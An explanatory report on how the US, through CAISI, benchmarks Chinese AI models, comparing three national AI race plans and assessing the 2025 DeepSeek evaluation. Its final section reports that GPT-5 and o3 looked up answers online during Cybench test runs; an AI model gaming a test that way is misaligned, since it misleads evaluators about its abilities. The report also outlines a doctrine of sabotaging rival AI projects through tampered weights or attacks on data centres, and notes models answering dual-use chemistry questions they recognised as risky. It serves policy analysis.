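# How and why the United States measures rival AI models: threat assessment in national-security AI race plans

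## What is adversary model benchmarking, and which US agency does it?

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, downloaded three AI models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers, and gave them the same tests as four American models. On 30 September it published results showing how far behind the Chinese models were.

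In adversary model benchmarking, a government tests a rival country's AI models and its own country's models on the same fixed set of tasks and compares the scores. In the United States, the public part of this work is done by CAISI, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for weights, measures and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, described the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Three American plans for an AI race with China, published in 2024 and 2025, each include a reason for the government to want such scores.

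### Models, benchmarks and tests

These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text, code or actions. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. All three DeepSeek models were open-weight, as was one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's GPT-5, another of the four, is closed, so outsiders can use it only through the company's service. A frontier model, open or closed, is at or near the highest capability available at a given date.

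A government agency can test an open-weight model without asking permission or showing the developer its questions, and the model cannot change during the test. To test a closed foreign model, the agency would have to send every question to the model's developer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent one, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions, which experts chose and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked. Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale kept the questions private, which makes DualChem a held-out benchmark, because a model trained on the questions can score well without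 being any better at chemistry.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent's score depends on the model, but also on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow, and on how well they word the instructions. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak, and testers can't detect this from the score alone. American officials have known about the problem since at least 2024, when President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the Energy Department to test a frontier model for nuclear risks without significant modifications and, where appropriate, again after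 fine-tuning (a round of extra training) or other changes that could raise its performance.

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses dangerous requests, and place others around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Downloaded weights include only the trained-in safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove these with further training. Trained-in safeguards also do not always work as expected. According to FedScoop, Scale found that models that recognised a DualChem question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases.

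Rival measurement is testing or estimating how capable another country's AI systems are, usually relative to one's own. It is broader than benchmarking because a government can also estimate the capabilities of a model it has never been able to run. Safety testing checks whether a model could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards hold, to help reduce the risk. DualChem is a tool for safety testing. A threat assessment is analysts' judgement, based on tests and intelligence, of what an adversary can do, what it might do and how much harm would follow.

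### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after the first international AI Safety Summit that year. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI Safety Institute to create new innovation centre* (2025), its job was to create measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before launching them. Participation was voluntary. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release.

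The National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 turned this into a detailed mandate. Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and gave it the unclassified testing. He assigned classified testing for offensive cyber threats to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends classified networks, and classified testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department.

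President Trump revoked Biden's AI policy in January 2025, and on 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In a statement reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he complained that regulation had come "under the guise of national security". The new task list has hardly changed since, except that "SI", for super intelligence, later replaced "AI". The table compares the institute's duties under the memorandum's section on testing with the current list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

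| Subject | Memorandum, October 2024 | Task list, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Main federal contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Main federal contact for testing and joint research |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, system autonomy, others as appropriate | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Quota | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days | None |
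| Rights and social harms | Privacy, discrimination, free expression, harassment, impersonation | None |
| Guidance | How to test for risks, manage them and check that mitigations work | Security guidelines, best practices, voluntary standards |
| General ability | Benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Evaluations of the capabilities of US and adversary systems |
| International competition | None | Adoption of foreign systems; state of the competition |
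| Dangers inside foreign systems | None | Security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways in), foreign influence |
| Reporting | Dangerous findings to the developer; a yearly report to the President | None |
| Other agencies | Collect their test results within 30 days | Develop methods and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| Foreign rules and standards | None in the section on testing | Resist burdensome foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of standards |

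When the center was renamed, FedScoop judged that its primary role was "more or less the same". That is fair for the top two rows, which cover most of what an American developer would notice, but less fair for the rest. The named risks no longer include rights and social harms or system autonomy, the risk that a model carries out harmful actions without human direction. CAISI also no longer has a duty to tell a developer about a dangerous finding, although it may still do so.

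The additions all concern other countries. In 2024 Biden also wanted to know how the United States compared with its competitors, but he gave that question to the National Economic Council, the President's economic policy staff. Its director was to coordinate a study of the private sector's competitive advantage, which could cover chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power. This comparison was based on the inputs to AI development and did not require running Chinese models. Lutnick's list moved the comparison to the people who test models. They already had a use for mathematics and coding benchmarks, as signs of general ability that might bear on public safety, and the same benchmarks can also be used to rank countries.

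The White House made the task more explicit a few weeks later. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, one of the three plans, it directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. It also recommended that CAISI join the intelligence agencies and others in collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects that matter for national security, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI, none of which contained the word "safety". One was to track "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI".

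### Where CAISI stands in late 2026

CAISI has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence." The order also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST's page still lists the center's work on Chinese models under the older name.

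Congress has not given the center a statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could reshape it by announcement, as one did in 2025. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee vote is the bill's last known step.

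Estimates of the center's budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year. An Associated Press investigation, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST budget slides from June 2026 list $11 million and a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more funding for the center, counted an operating budget of $15 million. Obernolte has said the center probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

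The Associated Press called the division "tiny" and reported staff departures, but gave no head count. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

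CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, such as its February 2025 research agreement with Scale, and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

The largest change to CAISI's position came from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a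 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any interpretation that would create mandatory licensing. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

This makes it harder to say who does the benchmarking. The order's wording does not limit the classified tests to American models, so the NSA may well be measuring Chinese ones too, and the public will not see the results. In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). CAISI is the agency that has done this work publicly, but it is now uncertain whether it will continue to do so. A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. In a letter of 26 June,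 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His main examples of its useful work were its evaluations of DeepSeek.

The record after that is untidy. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that it no longer published its research. Yet three of the six assessments of Chinese models came out after the reported instruction. Perhaps the halt applied mainly to American models, or perhaps officials have cleared some reports and held back others; the public accounts do not settle it. The published assessments are these:

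- 30 September 2025: DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1.
- Late 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI.
- 1 May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- July 2026: GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.
- 23 July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- September 2026: GLM-5.3, from Z.ai.

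## Why do the three plans want the state to measure AI progress?

The AI Action Plan is the only one of the three plans that comes from the government, and the only one that tells an agency to test Chinese models. Private authors wrote the other two, in June 2024 and March 2025, and readers often have to infer from the argument who would do the measuring and what they would measure.

### Situational Awareness: how long is the lead?

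Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and soon afterwards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. He expects an intelligence explosion between the two, in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that models will start to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028, that the explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029, and that superintelligence will exist by 2030.

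Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he calls The Project. The government could do this without nationalizing the leading labs, which might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. He argues that a private company cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that competition could push every lab through the intelligence explosion without enough care. He also does not want a chief executive to have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence.

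Aschenbrenner treats the government's involvement as inevitable but its timing as open. He would like it to begin a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time for tightening security, briefing officials and building a merged lab that works. For that much warning, officials would need to know how close American labs are to automating their own research, so they would have to measure the country's own systems first. He proposes no way of doing this. He expects officials to grasp the situation late and all at once, as they did with Covid in March 2020, perhaps after a model hacks a critical system by itself. He also describes a sound assessment that changed nothing for months. In 1941 the British government concluded that an atomic bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge at first ignored its report.

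The state must also know what China has. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. As part of his evidence, he noted in a footnote that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed to have reached GPT-4's level on LMSys more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. LMSys is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, so he was using public data to estimate the capability lag, the time a rival takes to match a leading model.

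He did not find it very reassuring, because he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese firms could already make AI chips with performance per dollar only two to three times worse than Nvidia's. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs were ahead in algorithms, and he thought this lead might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But a thief could pass on the essential recipe in an hour's phone call, and in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* he wrote that the labs could barely keep out amateur hackers. Without better security, he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Stealing a finished model's weights would be even worse, because China could then run copies of the automated researcher and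 start its own intelligence explosion.

If theft is that easy, released models are a poor guide to the US lead. A stolen algorithm might appear in a Chinese product only months later, and stolen weights might never appear in public. Benchmarks could therefore still show China a year behind when the lead had already disappeared.

This matters because Aschenbrenner's hopes for safety depend on the size of the lead. During the intelligence explosion, researchers may find that they cannot tell whether the newest systems are under control. The Project might then have to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from building stronger systems to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. A country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to do this. He thinks a two-year lead would allow enough time, but a two-month lead would leave no margin,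 and the government would almost certainly race on.

A lead gives a country time for safety only to the extent that officials are confident they have it. If the leader pauses while the rival keeps going, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause. A six-month pause turns a 24-month lead into an 18-month one, and a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Suppose officials estimate the lead at 12 months but could be wrong by eight months either way. The true lead is then between four and 20 months, and after a six-month pause the country could be anywhere from two months behind to 14 months ahead. An official who fears defeat above all will plan for a four-month lead and refuse to pause, even if the true lead is 20 months, while one who trusts the 12-month estimate may pause and lose the lead.

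The formula is incomplete. If Chinese developers depend on copying American work, an American pause would slow them down too, and would shorten the American lead by less than p. However, Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones during an intelligence explosion. An estimate of the lead would then go out of date very quickly, and a small error in months would mean a large error in capability.

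Aschenbrenner comes closest to describing the measurement in an imagined crisis. The Project's tests of its own system are ambiguous, with some warning signs, and its leaders are considering delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The leaders now need a safety test of the American system and an estimate of the Chinese one in the same week. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would produce either. He doubts that the usual processes could, and writes that the work will be less like years of "careful evaluations" and more like fighting a war. His plan needs a state evaluator, but he never asks for one. Intelligence agencies might also struggle to produce the Chinese estimate.

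Measuring the lead would also help the United States decide when to offer China a deal. Aschenbrenner thinks an arms-control treaty signed during a close race would collapse, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He wants the United States to make its offer once it is clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He expects China to accept because its leaders will know they cannot win. But an estimate that only American officials have seen won't persuade them of that. The deal therefore requires Chinese leaders to be sure of what American labs have built, while Aschenbrenner also wants those labs sealed against Chinese spies. The United States could achieve both, for instance through a demonstration, but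 he doesn't discuss how.

The dates forecast for The Project have not yet passed, but Washington's steps so far, such as the voluntary early access in the June 2026 order, are much milder. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and cites commercial deals and looser export controls as departures from the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. The argument about the lead has held up better. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping the evasion of export controls and distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone would have to measure the lead before and after such a policy to find out whether it had worked.

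### Superintelligence Strategy: is a rival making a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard a race for such a lead as one of the main dangers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which later built DualChem. They argue that China would not wait passively while the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot the site, they write, and a large share of the researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals.

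*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no dates, but it expects the same kind of acceleration as Aschenbrenner does. It calls fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even a tenfold overall speedup, it notes, would fit a decade of progress into a year. A state that kept control of this process might gain a "strategic monopoly", with enough power to put other states, even nuclear ones, at its mercy. If it lost control, everyone's survival might be at risk. Either outcome would be bad for rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before the outcome is known.

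From this the authors derive mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works roughly as follows:

1. A state starts a project that could give it a strategic monopoly, for example by handing AI research over to AI systems.
2. A rival's intelligence agencies find out, by reading the developer's internal messages, breaking into employees' phones or spying on its facilities.
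3. The rival's leaders decide that the project is an unacceptable risk. They have already made it known that they are ready to disable such projects.
4. If the work goes on, they sabotage it covertly. Insiders tamper with the weights or the training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
5. If that fails, they attack openly by computer, for instance through the data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
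6. Beyond that lie physical attacks on data centers, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
7. In the worst case, the rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If deterrence works, the later steps never happen, because a government that expects sabotage doesn't make the bid. The paper considers defense impractical. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. The paper also says it is describing a situation that already exists, not calling for attacks.

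Everything depends on the judgement in step 3, which requires the rival's leaders to know what a data center is being used for, how close the work is to an intelligence recursion, and whether the people running it have it under control. If they misjudge, they could sabotage a building that runs a chatbot service or let a real bid succeed. A released model's score is only indirect evidence for this judgement, because the system they are worried about is still unfinished.

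For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to rely on spying alone. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest a more speculative method, in which an AI system would examine a rival's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to agreed limits. This would be harder with a human inspector, who might learn and leak secrets.

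MAIM also requires rivals to measure American AI. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes, even mistakenly, that the state's project is too dangerous. So the United States has an interest in China measuring American AI at least accurately enough to tell a commercial data center from a bid for dominance. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the White House wants rivals to measure American AI.

The authors are much less definite about what should count as a bid. They set no threshold, and they list defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems", open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle. They reject AGI as a yardstick because people use the word in so many ways, and want policy to follow progress in a few dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An agency can test a downloaded model for all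 of these. But the metric they suggest for MAIM itself is the number of critical zero-days (software flaws the defender doesn't yet know about) that could disable a major AI project. This measures a state's own ability to carry out sabotage, so a government could score very well on it and still not know when to act.

The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states, suggests another way to assess a rival, which is to count its chips. The paper proposes a licensing system that records where every high-end AI chip is, with cameras in data centers and chips that report their location. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to make a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. If that is right, an analyst who knows how many chips a country has can estimate how good its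 models could be without running them. The estimate would be rough, because it would miss differences in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms.

In their nonproliferation proposals, Hendrycks and colleagues also explicitly call for mandatory government testing of models' safeguards, with controlled trials of whether a model could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon. They argue that the government has to be involved because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They think manual testing can be enough, without automated benchmarks. The tests are meant to make developers fix weak safeguards. Because nobody can recall open-weight models after release, they want independent risk evaluation beforehand and an international ban on releasing those as capable as an expert virologist.

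Yet they also write that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new best practices for safeguards, which can change every year. This is compatible with government testing, because government scientists may know whether a model's advice would produce a working weapon without knowing which filter would have blocked it. They would therefore let developers choose the safeguards, and make developers partly liable by default when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. They don't say which agency should do the testing, but they mention AI safety institutes, which then included CAISI, as a channel for passing threat intelligence to companies. CAISI's testing is still voluntary, so the mandatory part of the proposal has not come about.

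They do not expect test results alone to restrain a great power. They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that states would not pause once a test showed that a model had dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because militaries want exactly those abilities. A general may treat such a result as a reason to hurry, even if a safety official sees it as a reason to stop, and a state that sees the result for a rival's model may conclude that it has to catch up.

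The third part of their plan, competitiveness, covers the ordinary strength of a state: secure supplies of drones and AI chips, military use of AI, and laws for AI agents. They warn against judging a country by its inventions. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. A state may likewise have the best model and fall behind because its military is slow to adopt it. For economic strength, they propose tracking the share of high-end AI chips that a country makes at home and the share of its GDP that comes from AI, neither of which requires comparing American models with Chinese ones.

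### The AI Action Plan: what must agencies find out?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the comparison of models that the other two plans leave out. Its introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then the President's advisers on science, AI and national security. They predict an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once (page 1), but give no date for AGI or superintelligence. They expect the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Winning in this sense depends on who uses and sells AI as well as who has the best model, which helps explain why the measurements cover much more than capability.

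The AI Action Plan's instructions are policy recommendations that agencies had to turn into action. On the day the plan was published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed its section on evaluating national security risks but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and the work of agencies (Bullock 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

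Five recommendations concern rivals or frontier risks, and they are scattered across the document.

On page 4 of its plan, the White House tells CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The instruction is in a section on free speech, where the White House also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and tells agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The tests of Chinese models measure political content, not how far behind the models are. The White House doesn't say what the results will be used to decide. They could guide purchases or help to sell American AI abroad, since the White House warns on page 20 that allies might otherwise come to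 depend on rivals' technology.

On page 22, the White House plan asks for tests of frontier models for national security risks, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI leads these tests with the models' developers, so in practice they mostly cover American models. But the reasoning is partly about rivals. The White House argues that because the United States is ahead, the risks in American models are probably a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

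This is a clever use of a lead, and quite different from Aschenbrenner's. If testers find that a new American model can break into a certain kind of network, a Chinese model may later be able to do the same, so defenders can start on repairs. They also need to know how far behind Chinese developers are, because they have a year to fix the network if the gap is a year but may not have enough time if it is three months. Testing American models gives no warning of a capability that a Chinese lab develops first. Even when the tests correctly predict what a Chinese model will be able to do, they can understate the danger if the American model is closed and the Chinese model that matches it is open-weight, with fewer safeguards.

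Under a separate recommendation on the same page, CAISI and the national security agencies are to look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. This recommendation also includes comparing American and adversary capabilities, which was already on CAISI's task list. Assessing capability and assessing safety require different evidence, because a model's capability does not show whether it is safe to install.

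On page 6, the White House recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects and assigns the work to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and its own science office. Of the five recommendations, only this one could cover a model its developer has not released, so it comes nearest to what Aschenbrenner's pause and MAIM would need. CAISI's part is unclear. Its staff could help analysts interpret what spies collect, but the text doesn't say so, and it doesn't name a decision that the intelligence should inform.

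The last comparison, on pages 5 and 6, is of how far each side has adopted AI for national security. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to keep updating their assessments of how American adoption compares with that of competitors and adversaries. The White House calls these "net assessments", a Pentagon term for weighing two sides' strengths against each other. Here it does state a purpose, which is for the military and the intelligence agencies to adjust their own adoption of AI in response. Hendrycks and colleagues make the case for this better with their example of the tank than the document does.

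The White House plan also includes a good deal of support for testing itself. CAISI is to publish guidance that helps agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes and to host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year (page 10). It and other agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers and keep national security evaluations up to date (page 22). The plan also calls for closer monitoring of where advanced chips end up (page 21), which would give analysts some of the same information as Hendrycks and colleagues' licensing system.

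The White House plan says much less about how to act on the results. It doesn't say what should happen if a test shows that an American model can help someone build a weapon, or if China turns out to be closer to catching up than officials thought. It praises open-weight models for their value to innovation and leaves the decision to release them to the developer (page 4). Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, by contrast, would keep a model's weights private if tests showed it was dangerous enough in virology.

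### Where the plans diverge

The table compares the plans on the points above.

| | Situational Awareness | Hendrycks and colleagues | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, superintelligence by 2030 | States will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance; no dates | Economic and military gains for the country with the largest AI ecosystem; no dates |
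| What the state must know | How long the lead is, and whether China has stolen it | Whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance; whether models could arm terrorists | Weapons risks; flaws, propaganda and capability in Chinese models; foreign projects; military adoption |
| Whose systems | American and Chinese, including unreleased ones | Rivals' unfinished projects; domestic models | American and adversary models; foreign projects; armed forces' use of AI |
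| Who measures | Nobody named | Spies and inspectors abroad; unnamed government testers at home | CAISI for models, with defense and intelligence agencies for the rest |
| Decision served | Whether to pause for safety; when to offer China a deal | Whether to threaten or carry out sabotage; whether safeguards are good enough | How the military should adopt AI; otherwise mostly unstated |
| State evaluator | Implied | Requested for safeguards, implied for rivals | Requested |

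The same test result would also lead to different responses under the three plans. Suppose a reliable test put China three months behind. Aschenbrenner would see almost no room for safety work and would want the labs locked down at once. Hendrycks and colleagues might be fairly calm. They think a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, so they would see more danger in the two-year American lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for, because it gives China a reason to attack. The White House would probably treat a three-month lead as a reason to build faster and enforce export controls more strictly, though it would have drawn much the same conclusion from a two-year lead.

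The plans also disagree about how much a rival should be allowed to see. Aschenbrenner wants security that can withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that implausible and partly harmful, since it would drive out foreign researchers and make China more suspicious. They would settle for keeping out well-funded terrorists. The White House wants military and intelligence data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable states (page 16), but it also tells CAISI to publish some of what it learns about Chinese models.

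None of the three plans specifies how accurate the measurement has to be. Aschenbrenner comes closest to a standard when he contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead, and a fairly crude test could tell those apart. A decision to stop work for six months because of a one-year lead would need a much more accurate test.

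## What did the 2025 tests of DeepSeek find, and how sound were they?

In its first published comparison, dated 30 September 2025, CAISI ranked DeepSeek behind American developers on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also reported on the political content of its answers. The evidence for these findings varies a lot in quality, and one finding was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

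The three DeepSeek models were R1, which made the company famous in January 2025; R1-0528, its 28 May revision; and V3.1, the most capable of the three. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss. NIST counted 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the results describe the model a company would install, not DeepSeek's app, which may have its own filters.

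CAISI called the results preliminary and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" (quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*).

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In December 2025, CAISI listed scores for most of the same models when it evaluated Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

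| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
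| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The "20%" is a relative difference, not a gap in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks, a gap of 12 percentage points. The cyber gaps are far bigger, with the leading American model solving 82% more tasks than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and 84% more on Cybench. "Over 20%" is accurate, but it describes the software gap and greatly understates the cyber one.

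Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, read the results as showing near parity in science and mathematics in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025). That is right for MMLU-Pro, but every model in the table scored between 85% and 91% on that test, and scores so high and close together can't separate the models. His reading is too generous to DeepSeek on OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1 by 14 points, more than the gap in software.

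The "best American model" also varied by field. Opus 4 had the largest lead over V3.1 in software, and GPT-5 had the largest in mathematics. With GPT-5 as the only reference, the software gap falls from 22% to 15%. But GPT-5 still beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, so the American lead doesn't depend on choosing a different model for each field. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on six, losing to gpt-oss only in cyber. On the narrower question of which country had the best open-weight model in September 2025, these results favored China, while the headline favored the United States.

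*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, is the most detailed attack on the evaluation. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, which comply with requests that others refuse, and he has a stake in open weights. He complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon (it did include one open American model, gpt-oss), and relied partly on private benchmarks that others can't check. Leaving out these weaker models does little to weaken the capability finding, because CAISI needed only frontier models to measure how far DeepSeek was from the frontier. The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, but it applies to any held-out benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which are public and which anyone can rerun, show the same gap.

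A better reason for caution is how small the tests were and how they were run. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so Opus 4's seven-point lead over V3.1 amounts to fewer than three tasks and means very little. CAISI also found cheating when it reviewed transcripts of Cybench runs. GPT-5 had looked up an answer online in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one, but CAISI found no instances for R1 or R1-0528. Even if each instance gained GPT-5 a whole task, that would explain only 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

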